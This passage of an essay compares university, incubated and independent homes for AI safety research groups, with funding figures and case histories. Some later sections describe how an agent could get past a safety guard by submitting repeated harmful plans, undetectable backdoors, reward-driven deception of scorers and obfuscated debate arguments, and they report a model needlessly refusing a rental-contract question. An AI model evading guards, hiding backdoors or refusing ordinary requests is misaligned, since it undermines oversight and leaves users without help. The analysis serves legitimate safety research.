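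Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty. It made several serious missteps because it misjudged how others at Oxford would take its messages, and it needed friendly people who could explain each side to the other. It also kept its informal structure too long as it grew. These admissions deserve some weight because Sandberg had reason to blame Oxford, and does so elsewhere in the same report.

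Several people told Ough that FHI's relations with the faculty worsened after a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. But Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls having to repair relations years earlier, so the trouble predated Timpson. The institute's growth probably explains the timing better. By the end of the 2010s, FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, attracted more money and attention, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world.

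This makes Oxford's private explanation fairly plausible. A faculty with few administrators had taken in an institute that wanted to hire quickly, in many disciplines and with millions of pounds to spend. But this doesn't explain why the faculty barred fundraising as well as hiring, or why nobody found FHI a bigger home elsewhere in such a large university. Neglect by FHI's leaders may be part of the reason, because they had few allies when they needed them. Hostility may explain the rest, but almost all the evidence for it comes from FHI's side. Timpson declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its standard statement.

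Ough also noted that the Global Priorities Institute, another young centre studying big questions, was still operating in the same faculty in November 2024. He described it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. So the faculty could tolerate such a centre, at least for some years, if it behaved more like the rest of the faculty.

### Berkeley and its support charity

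The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the closest thing to a counterexample. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it at Berkeley in 2016 to work on the technical foundations of safe AI. It was still active in 2026, when it invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a founding grant of $5,555,550 to CHAI. A later grant of $11,955,246 over five years paid for more research and student training. Five years is about long enough to support a student through a doctorate, and Sandberg advises that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. CHAI also has a more natural host than FHI had. Russell is a professor of computer science, and an AI centre led by a computer scientist can hire people whom the neighbouring department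 would recognise as colleagues.

CHAI has also had administrative help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity that supports university research groups. BERI received $403,890 in July 2017 for its core costs and its collaboration with CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Such a charity can hire a contractor, buy equipment or pay for a workshop without sending each request through the university.

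BERI has since offered its help to other universities. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* records a further grant of $70,000 in October 2023 for BERI to take on more groups the following year. The funder's reason was that BERI supplies services that are "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". If researchers at several universities need a charity to do their purchasing and hiring, then slow administration is not unique to philosophy at Oxford.

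This arrangement suits problems like Kulveit's, where the money was available but the university could not easily hire the engineers. An outside charity can put a programmer on its own payroll, but it cannot appoint a professor, renew a university contract or overrule a dean. The arrangement therefore helps with a centre's daily work but does not protect the centre from closure.

### Carnegie Mellon and Binghamton

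Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has a newer centre with a narrower purpose. The university's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* explains that experiments on today's systems have been an important advance, but that a field devoted entirely to them may miss problems that have yet to appear. The centre tries to identify those problems using what researchers have learned from current models. This work suits a university well because it takes time and colleagues in several fields, and doesn't require access to a company's unreleased models.

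The centre's funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's most important funder in FHI's later years and gave CHAI about $17.5 million. University centres are therefore less independent than they look. A change of priorities at one foundation could hurt several of them at once, and if the foundation's next influx of money depends on AI companies' stock market listings, the centres are also slightly tied to those companies.

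New York State has tried a different source of money. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of Bloomberg. SUNY (2026) called it the first independent AI research centre at any public university in the United States. That claim is questionable, because Berkeley is also a public university and its centre, CHAI, was already almost ten years old.

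The gift pays for leaders, researchers and their work. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* still described the state's part, $25 million for a building and equipment, as "proposed". The centre would use temporary premises while the university lobbied for the money to build permanent ones. The examples of existing research at Binghamton included work on cyberbullying, clickbait and robots for people with impaired vision, which is quite different from testing frontier models.

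The plan had become more ambitious by the formal launch on 10 November. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will test the most advanced models independently, develop standards for doing so and train researchers. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that it will bring together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions around the state. The centre's backing now includes the $25 million and state support for running costs. The centre will use computing from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative whose board Secunda chairs, according to CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York.

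The centre's interim leaders are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, head of research at Columbia University. The state is still recruiting nationally. The figure of 80 scientists is therefore the size of a network, and a poor guide to how many people will work on frontier models full time.

One advantage of a network over FHI's position is that no single faculty employs everyone, so none can end the whole project by letting contracts lapse. But the directors do not control their colleagues' posts or time, and a joint project may need approval from several universities' administrations instead of one.

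Hochul justified the centre by saying that the stakes were too high to take AI companies at their word. At the state's request, the centre will work with New York's new AI office, which is registering large developers under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. From January 2027 those developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These rules will give the state more information, but they do not give the centre's scientists access to unreleased models, so the scientists can test only what the public can use unless the companies agree to more. The centre also plans to work with industry partners, and if those include frontier companies, it will have to protect its independence from the firms whose models it tests.

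Binghamton's ties to government carry a different risk. State support gives the centre standing that FHI took many years to earn, but a future governor or legislature may not share Hochul's enthusiasm. A change of government might end the testing programme, though a tenured professor would keep their post.

### Oxford's failures and the general ones

Some of FHI's problems came from a poor match between the institute and its host. Few universities would put a 40-person institute for AI, biosecurity and forecasting under philosophers, and few directors would give so little attention to the people who controlled their hiring. The long ban on fundraising also seems unusual, and it shocked Chappell, who knows academic philosophy well. A centre in a computer science department, with a director who goes to faculty meetings and a manager who knows the university's rules, has a good chance of avoiding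 these problems.

A centre would have other weaknesses even with a supportive dean. Temporary grants lead to temporary contracts, and a faculty can close a centre by letting them expire. Administrators who mainly serve teaching departments will often be slow to help a group that wants to hire engineers next month, which is why BERI helps groups at more than one university. FHI's staff made up for that slowness by sacrificing their health and family lives, and Flynn has asked others not to do the same.

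A founder can reduce these risks by negotiating before the money arrives, while the university still has a reason to make concessions. Permanent posts for two or three senior researchers would give the centre people who can hold grants and whom the university could not easily remove by letting contracts expire. A written agreement could set a notice period for closure and let unspent grants move to another institution if the funder consents. FHI had few such protections in 2020, by which time Oxford already had the £13.3 million.

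## The case for starting inside an institute and then separating

The Future of Humanity Institute never spent much of its largest grant, because Oxford held the money and controlled the hiring. A young research group can try to avoid this problem by relying on a host's payroll, bank account and reputation for its first year or two, then becoming a separate legal body and taking its staff, contracts and money with it.

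Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also hosts new organisations for a fee, argues for this sequence in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*. A new organisation has many decisions to make, so it gains a lot from ready-made systems and loses little by following somebody else's rules. The balance changes as the group grows and can pay for its own accountants. Rethink Priorities has a financial interest in this argument, but its reasoning fits what happened at Oxford.

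### LawZero's beginnings at Mila

Incubation usually begins with a senior scientist at the host who wants to do something outside its normal programme. At Mila, the Quebec AI institute, that scientist was its founder, Yoshua Bengio. Mila is a nonprofit with 197 faculty members and more than 1,200 student researchers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that Bengio tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and found the pace of progress alarming. He became the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, but the companies did not pause.

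In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio traces the organisation to a new direction in his scientific work. By spring 2024 he was working on what would become LawZero. He wanted to build a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could check the actions other AI systems propose and block the ones likely to cause harm.

The next step is to raise money. A project that does not yet exist in law cannot accept a donation, so donors give to the host, which must spend the gift on the purpose they named. LawZero (2025) lists five donors from its incubation phase, but not the amounts they gave: the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The list does not necessarily show where the money originated, because the Silicon Valley Community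 Foundation passes on money for other funders, including Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving. According to Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report*, the institute secured nearly $2 million in donations that year for Bengio's work on AI safety and public policy, but some of that may have paid for things other than LawZero.

The clearest practical advantage of incubation is that the host can employ researchers before the new organisation exists. LawZero launched on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers, a few weeks at most after it incorporated in May, so Mila or some other institution must have employed them while the team took shape. A founder who starts by registering a charity may spend the first months on forms before anyone does research.

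In March 2025, before the launch, Bengio announced that he would step down as Mila's scientific director and become an adviser. This gave him more time for safety research and meant that he would not be directing the science at both organisations. In September Mila gave his old post to Hugo Larochelle, a former student of his who had led Google's AI research lab in Montreal.

LawZero then appointed Sam Ramadori to run the organisation as executive director and co-president, with Bengio as the other co-president and scientific director. Ramadori had been chief executive of BrainBox AI, a start-up that uses AI to make buildings more efficient, and before that a partner at two investment firms. METR divided the work similarly in April 2024, a few months after leaving its host, when Emma Abele became executive director and Beth Barnes moved to head of research.

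The board came later. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named six directors, whom it called its initial appointments:

- Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
- Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive
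- Bengio himself

Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. An executive search firm, a nonprofit consultancy and a law firm helped with the appointments and the governance structure. The board's priorities for its first year included raising money and deciding how to obtain computing power.

Moving people and contracts to the new body is slow. Each employee needs a contract with the new employer, and foreign staff may need new visas. Funders have to agree before the host transfers their remaining grant money. The host must also assign or license any software and inventions it owns.

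Some of LawZero's staff came directly from Mila. According to LawZero's profile *Justine Gauthier*, its general counsel has been involved since the project began at Mila, where she was responsible for legal affairs and corporate governance. She is also secretary of LawZero's board. Catherine Saine, who runs operations, moved from Mila in late 2025.

### The ties that remain

LawZero still works on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and it calls Mila its "operating partner". LawZero does not explain the term in its announcements, nor does Mila in its impact report, and the two organisations do not appear to have published an agreement. Mila could be handling payroll, computer support and purchasing, or it could be providing little more than office space, since it earns part of its income from leasing.

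LawZero benefits from staying close to Mila because it can recruit from one of the world's largest groups of AI researchers, and students can try out LawZero's ideas without moving to another city. Gauthier already knows whatever commitments LawZero made while it was part of Mila. The institute also has plenty of experience spinning off projects. It supported 12 new start-ups in the year to autumn 2025, bringing the number founded by its researchers to 53.

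The most obvious risk is a conflict of interest if Mila wants to raise the rent or LawZero wants to buy services elsewhere. Pisano runs Mila and has a legal duty to act in LawZero's interests. Bengio advises Mila and leads LawZero, and Gauthier would be negotiating with her former employer. The usual remedy is for people with a conflict to take no part in the decision. That could work at LawZero because, according to the biographies LawZero published, the other four directors hold no post at Mila. Donors could judge the arrangement more easily if LawZero published the price of Mila's services and the notice that either side must give.

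It is unclear from LawZero's announcement whether Pisano sits on the board as an individual or because Mila has a right to the seat. Mila's formal influence ends when she leaves the board if the seat is hers alone, but Mila keeps a vote indefinitely if the seat belongs to its chief executive.

A second risk is that outsiders confuse the two organisations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article, credits Mila in its summary with building LawZero's system. Mila contributes to this confusion by counting LawZero's launch among its own achievements in its impact report. The confusion does little harm while both organisations have good reputations. But Mila does contract research for industry and has 176 partner organisations, while LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from commercial pressure. Critics of a Mila client could reasonably ask whether LawZero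 is as separate as it claims.

None of this suggests that Mila controls LawZero. With the money Canada and Germany have promised, LawZero could afford to rent another office and hire its own administrators. It had about 40 staff in July 2026, and Ramadori expected it to have 100 within a year, so it may need to move anyway.

But LawZero is a poor guide to how incubation would go for anyone else. Bengio founded its host, Mila, had directed Mila's research for years and is the most cited computer scientist in the world. He could expect help from the institute that an unknown researcher with an equally good idea could not.

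### GovAI's exit from Oxford

GovAI's history is a better test because its founder did not control the host institute. Allan Dafoe brought the project from Yale to Oxford, where it became a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute.

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. GovAI explained that Oxford would not let him hold both posts and that the centre's status at the university depended on his appointment there, so the centre had to leave or find another arrangement. It had already considered becoming a nonprofit, because it expected much lower administrative overhead and more freedom to expand. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so they benefited less from an Oxford affiliation.

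GovAI became fully independent in stages. When it relaunched, its temporary fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, also headed the AI governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was in the building too. Open Philanthropy and two other philanthropic funders provided the money.

Separation changed who could approve a new post. GovAI still shared a building and some staff with the Future of Humanity Institute, but while the institute's hiring freeze continued, GovAI was soon advertising for a chief of staff and a research fellow and taking applications for a summer fellowship. It also planned its first conference and a set of student prizes. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the field offers, and it favours separation, since the institute stayed in the university and closed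 while GovAI is still operating.

Separation also removed a safeguard. Oxford's refusal, whatever the reason, would have prevented an AI company employee from running a university centre on AI governance. GovAI's first plan for operating outside Oxford kept Dafoe as co-leader while he worked at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement objected that this was a severe conflict of interest. Regulation of AI could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, and GovAI's research agenda included how states might take control of AI companies.

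GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would take no part in the relevant decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsible the companies were. It also wanted a board without a majority from industry. These rules are sensible for single decisions. They do less about the reader's deeper worry that a conflicted leader might steer an organisation away from a subject altogether, because there would then be no decision for the leader to sit out.

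By the relaunch, Dafoe's role had shrunk. As president, he advised GovAI and worked on some of its research, while Garfinkel ran the organisation. GovAI did not say whether the objection had influenced this. Still, the final arrangement was more independent than the first plan, and GovAI adopted it without a university requiring it to.

### MATS and its changing hosts

MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars), a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group of students and faculty at Stanford University. Even then, charities outside Stanford handled much of the money. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records that just over $1 million for the second group of trainees went to BERI, the charity that supports Berkeley's centre. For the third group,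 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million to another charity, AI Safety Support.

Stanford's involvement then ended. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* describes a $2.6 million grant for a collaboration between BERI and MATS and does not mention the university. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when MATS began operating as a separate charity. BERI transferred $1.5 million to MATS in the first half of that year and another $450,000 in March 2025. These payments were probably the remainder of earlier grants, and if so, they show how long it can take to separate two organisations' accounts.

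Stanford contributed the people and the first idea for MATS. BERI and AI Safety Support provided most of what a host normally would, so MATS could leave Stanford without having to move its money out of the university's accounts. MATS has since produced other organisations, including Leap Laboratories, an AI interpretability company.

### Hosts outside the universities

An independent research organisation can also act as host, as the Alignment Research Center did for METR. METR announced in September 2023 that it planned to leave and completed the spin-out eleven weeks later. A group can leave that quickly when its host has no faculty board to consult or university pay scale to follow. METR has had little trouble raising money on its own, securing commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

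FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, took longer to separate from the Safe AI Forum, which brings together scientists from different countries to discuss extreme risks. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the forum started as a sponsored project in 2023, and both sides always meant the arrangement to be temporary. The forum obtained its own charitable status, then finished moving its activities out of FAR.AI by May 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board "in a personal capacity", so FAR.AI has no claim on the seat if he leaves. LawZero leaves that point open in Pisano's case.

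Rethink Priorities hosts projects as a service. Its own staff start some of them, which eventually close or spin out, while others have outside founders and pay a fee. Rethink Priorities helped launch Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, and continued as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch started in April 2022 and by the end of its first year had 13 people, many of them part-time, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

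Apollo Research followed in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, made sure the money went to charitable purposes and the project complied with employment law. Sponsored projects also had to follow the sponsor's policies on harassment and conflicts of interest, so a new group had these rules before it had time to write its own.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, by the end of 2025 its team of five had supported 15 projects, run 16 hiring rounds for them, brought in 114 staff and obtained 32 British and American work visas. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, credited the team with saving hundreds of hours of work. His claim comes from the sponsor's own publicity, but the hiring figures make it believable.

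Few groups get this help. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the same date, about 13 for every project it supported. A fiscal sponsor also cannot offer doctoral students, academic freedom or the prestige of a university. Epoch and Apollo managed without these, perhaps because their audiences cared more about data and test results than about where the researchers worked.

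Both groups have since left and taken different legal forms. *Our Funding* describes Epoch AI as a tax-exempt charity in its own right. Apollo Research had told its philanthropic funders since 2023 that it might become a company. Donations it had already received stayed with the nonprofit, which Apollo said would spend them in line with its mission, for example on building up the field of AI evaluation.

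Sometimes the host decides to separate. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, spent two years building a programme on advanced AI. Its board then moved the programme into a new foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the centre explains that the subject had become a mainstream concern in European institutions and was changing so fast that it needed its own organisation. Arq is financially independent of the centre, so it must raise its own money. The centre will continue to work on AI among other technologies, and the two may seek support from the same funders.

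### A million-dollar grant by three routes

Suppose a foundation offers $1 million to a scientist who wants to start a small safety team. The scientist could receive the money through a university, a fiscal sponsor or a new charity. These routes differ in cost and in how long it takes before anyone can start work.

Universities add a charge for buildings and administration, called overhead, to the direct costs of research. GovAI expected lower overhead outside Oxford but gave no figures, so the university rates here are illustrative. Foundations often pay about 15 per cent on top of direct costs, while American universities commonly charge the federal government 50 per cent or more.

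Rethink Priorities' fees for new projects typically start at 14 per cent. Ashgro, a smaller fiscal sponsor, charges on a scale that starts at 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that both charge their fee on the whole grant.

A standalone charity pays no fee but has to buy the same services. Rethink Priorities' own spending gives a rough idea of the cost. In 2024 it spent $20.4 million, 19 per cent of it on management and almost 3 per cent on fundraising (*Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report*, 2025).

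| Route | Assumed cost | Left for the research | Needed before the first salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, foundation rate | 15% on top of direct costs | $870,000 | The department approves the post and grade, and a panel appoints |
| University, full rate | 50% on top of direct costs | $667,000 | The same |
| Rethink Priorities | 14% of the grant | $860,000 | The sponsor accepts the project and signs an agreement |
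| Ashgro, lowest fee | 5% of the grant | $950,000 | The same |
| Standalone charity | 22% of spending | $780,000 | Incorporation, a board, a bank account, payroll and usually tax status |

Surprisingly, the standalone charity keeps less for research than a project with a sponsor. The real gap could be larger, because a charity with $1 million has to pay for accounts, insurance and legal advice that a charity with $20 million spreads over many more projects. It could also be smaller, because a sponsored project still needs its own manager, whom the fee does not cover. The 22 per cent is an estimate that depends on how staff divided their time between research and administration, which the auditors described as a matter of significant judgement.

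The university's charge may also cover offices, a library and the company of other researchers, which a sponsored team would have to find for itself. At the foundation rate, a university is good value for a scientist who doesn't need to hire quickly.

Typical times to a first hire are hard to find for any of the three routes, but the routes differ in what can delay it. A fiscal sponsor already has a payroll, and Ashgro hires the project's leader as its own employee, so the first salary can start soon after the agreement. Acceptance can also be quick. Rethink Priorities set a deadline of 6 January for its 2025 intake and promised applicants news of the next stage by 10 January. A university also has a payroll, but the scientist must wait for the department and the panel.

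A new charity can legally hire as soon as it has incorporated and opened a bank account, but many foundations give only to organisations that already have charitable tax status. Luthien, a small AI safety nonprofit, was still waiting for the American tax authority's decision in early 2026 when it chose to become a public benefit corporation instead. It wanted to join a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit organisations, and it had found grant funding too slow.

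A sponsor that charges a percentage fee can suit a small project but becomes expensive as the project grows. In April 2023 Epoch received $6.9 million from Open Philanthropy. A 14 per cent fee on that grant would be about $970,000, enough to pay several administrators. Epoch may have negotiated a lower rate, since the fee depends on a project's size and needs. But a group that receives grants this large will eventually ask whether it could handle its own administration more cheaply.

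### When groups leave

Groups seldom leave when a cost calculation would suggest. GovAI left because of a job offer, and Arq left because a board decided that Arq's subject had outgrown the think tank. Apollo stayed with its sponsor for more than two years and left when it wanted investors. Founders should agree on the terms of departure at the start, including who owns the name, the software and the unspent grants, because they may have little time to negotiate later.

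The host institute also loses people when a group leaves. When GovAI left, the Future of Humanity Institute could not freely recruit replacements. Mila lost its scientific director to LawZero, but it had a strong candidate to succeed him and more than 1,200 students. A large institute can treat spin-outs as part of its purpose, but a small one may have good reason to discourage them.

A host also has little control over what its people do next. Two of Epoch AI's co-founders have left to start organisations with very different aims, although Sevilla says in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch is not a company incubator. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo to study how AI systems might deceive people. Tamay Besiroglu left with three other employees to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating people's jobs. Donors who support a research group to improve safety may also be training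 the founders of companies they would not choose to fund.

The record probably makes incubation look better than it is. LawZero, METR and GovAI are well known because they survived. Projects that closed while still inside a host left few announcements, and nobody seems to have counted them. The successful groups also had unusual advantages, such as Bengio's reputation or a large grant in the first year, and some might have done just as well without a host.

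Separating from an institute does not reduce dependence on a single funder. MATS received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, roughly $20 million of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient's recommendation. MATS has its own board and bank account, but it would struggle to replace that money if Coefficient withdrew its support.

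## The case for research that does not depend on the companies

An organisation with its own board and bank account may still need a frontier company's permission to do its research. Some researchers avoid this by designing and training their own AI systems, proving theorems, or experimenting on open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back once people have downloaded them.

These researchers also think the companies neglect important work. Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 as Sequent Research, argues in its founding statement that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Someone who joins a company to try something else tends to get drawn into urgent work on the next model.

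Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then at the UK AI Security Institute. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that companies study future systems mainly by experimenting on the strongest models they have. He expects a sharp change once models become too capable for people to judge their work, and none of today's evidence comes from beyond that point. Researchers outside the companies can build a mathematical model of a superintelligent system or run a small experiment designed to reproduce one expected problem, and they might therefore learn as much from either as from a test on the newest model.

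Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Amodei thought it would. Irving's doubts come partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot of about 2022. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after its developers trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a more capable model would not make that mistake. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had just refused to answer a question about his rental contract, apparently treating it as a possible cyberattack. These are anecdotes, and a needless refusal is much less worrying than a racist poem, but they show why someone might want evidence other than the good behaviour of current models.

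### Scientist AI

LawZero's Scientist AI is the best-funded project of this kind. Companies usually train a model to continue human writing and then reward it for completing tasks. Yoshua Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose, because people write in pursuit of their own aims and rewards favour whatever gets a high score, which can include deceiving the person scoring the model. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and, according to the Canadian business news site The Logic, no memory.

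Bengio's design has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When the data fit several theories, the system should keep all of them and weight each by how likely it is. The estimated risk of an action is then a weighted average:

P(harm | action, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

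Suppose an AI agent working for a hospital wants to delete some old files. The numbers here are invented.

| Theory about the files | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses them | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Staff consult them occasionally | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| A patient-monitoring system reads them | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

A system that relied on only the most likely theory would detect no danger. The weighted average gives a risk of 0.59 per cent, or about 1 in 170. If the hospital blocks any action with a risk above 1 in 1,000, the agent has to ask a person or find a safer way. The Scientist AI only estimates the risk and has no task of its own that the deletion would help or hinder.

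LawZero also hopes to use such systems to speed up scientific discovery and to study the risks of AI itself.

LawZero needs its own researchers and computing because it objects to the way companies train their models. A guard built from a company's model might have the same hidden goals as the agent it was checking, so LawZero has to invent a different training method and train models with it. The guard must also be roughly as capable as the agent, or it will not foresee the effects of a clever plan.

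LawZero's home page describes Scientist AI as free of hidden goals and its predictions as "fully interpretable and auditable", but these are aims for a system still in development. Even if LawZero achieves them, somebody will have to decide what counts as harm, which is harder to define than rain or a failed exam. People could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. Safety would then depend on who controlled the system as well as how LawZero had trained it.

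An agent might also get past the guard by trying repeatedly. If the guard wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. A sensible operator would switch the agent off after a few refusals, so the guard needs human supervisors who respond to its warnings.

### LawZero's money and computing

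LawZero launched in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. Two months later, the Gates Foundation gave it a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, LawZero could not yet say how much money it wanted from the Canadian government.

Canada and Germany announced their commitment on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. LawZero will use the money to hire scientists, open an office in Berlin and obtain large-scale computing. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, in partnership with Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

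LawZero's own announcement gives 300 million Canadian dollars as the maximum. Fortin's report omits the split between the two governments, the timetable and any conditions. Those terms will strongly affect LawZero's independence. If ministers approve each year's payment separately, they will have far more influence than if they hand over most of the money at the start.

LawZero's commitment is large for a charity but very small compared with a frontier company's budget. Assuming an exchange rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, it comes to about US$216 million, which would cover less than two days of Anthropic's costs. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 imply costs of about US$34.5 billion, or US$126 million a day.

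Anthropic's costs include salaries and the computing that serves its customers, so a fairer comparison would count only computing for research and training. If that were a tenth of the total, Anthropic would still spend as much as LawZero's commitment in 17 days. LawZero can test its ideas on small models for much less. But if the guard has to match the agent, LawZero will eventually need a much larger budget or a partner that already has the computers.

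### Market and government pressure

In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA also donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero did not state the amount.

Under the announced terms, NVIDIA has no say in the research, and it cannot buy shares in LawZero because LawZero is a charity. But NVIDIA sells chips to the frontier companies, so it profits from the race that LawZero considers dangerous. It also develops its own models, called Nemotron. LawZero might hesitate to support a policy that would hurt NVIDIA, such as a limit on the computing power companies may use for training. The arrangement with Hypertec and 5C should make LawZero less dependent on further gifts.

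LawZero has said that it is a nonprofit so that it can be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). On its home page, LawZero now mentions only market pressures and thanks its "government partners". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because LawZero has no investors to repay and no product it must sell this year, but it depends on two governments.

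Both governments have aims besides safety. In February 2026, when they first named LawZero as a possible area for cooperation, they also launched an alliance to build up "sovereign" AI and rely less on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that investing in Scientist AI would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built safely and "on Canadian terms".

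LawZero, by contrast, describes AI as a global public good. The two aims fit together while LawZero is hiring scientists in Montreal and Berlin. They could conflict if the quickest way to make AI safer were to give LawZero's method to an American company, or if its research embarrassed a Canadian or German one. Having two government backers gives LawZero some protection, since one might continue its support if the other withdrew.

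### Provable guarantees

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) takes its method from cryptography. Modern cryptographers first define security, for example by requiring that an eavesdropper learn nothing useful from a coded message. They then design a scheme and prove that breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem they believe is too hard.

RESI accepts that testing is crucial for finding failures, but argues that it cannot show that an important kind of failure is absent. For example, in 2022 two of its founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and two colleagues proved that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test of its behaviour will find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A buyer would therefore need some assurance beyond testing about how the developer had trained the model.

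RESI also plans to study whether safety guarantees still hold when people combine systems. One model might refuse to give complete instructions for a weapon but provide half of them, and a second model might provide the other half. Each model would have followed a narrow safety rule, but a user with access to both could still build the weapon.

The comparison with cryptography has limits, because defining harm in a way that covers everything an AI system might do is much harder than the fairly easy task of defining what an eavesdropper should not learn. RESI expects some attempts to fail and counts proofs of impossibility among its intended results, because designers would then know which guarantees no system can provide. Its possible topics range from checking work that one system delegates to another to legal mechanisms for superintelligence, but it has not yet announced its working groups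 or their leaders.

### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus. Timaeus is a research group known for its work on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that helps explain how a network's internal structure develops during training. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on this. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and US$100 million to US$150 million in initial funding.

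Resolution will pursue several approaches at once and admits that all of them could fail. Its research directors will choose their own topics and staff, and will report to Irving. The founders expect partial successes to complement each other. For instance, learning theory might show when in training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, while another group works out what the behaviour should be.

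One of those approaches is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that an honest debater can expose a dishonest one, so that the judge need not be as capable as either. While Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who later led METR, to test the idea with people. The human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses, but there was one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could find, because the honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere.

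Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem, known as obfuscated arguments. Today's models lose accuracy after a few rounds of debate, so tests on them may not reveal how a superintelligent debater would exploit the problem. Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments while at a frontier company, but her experiment needed only people and physics problems, so an independent group could have run it.

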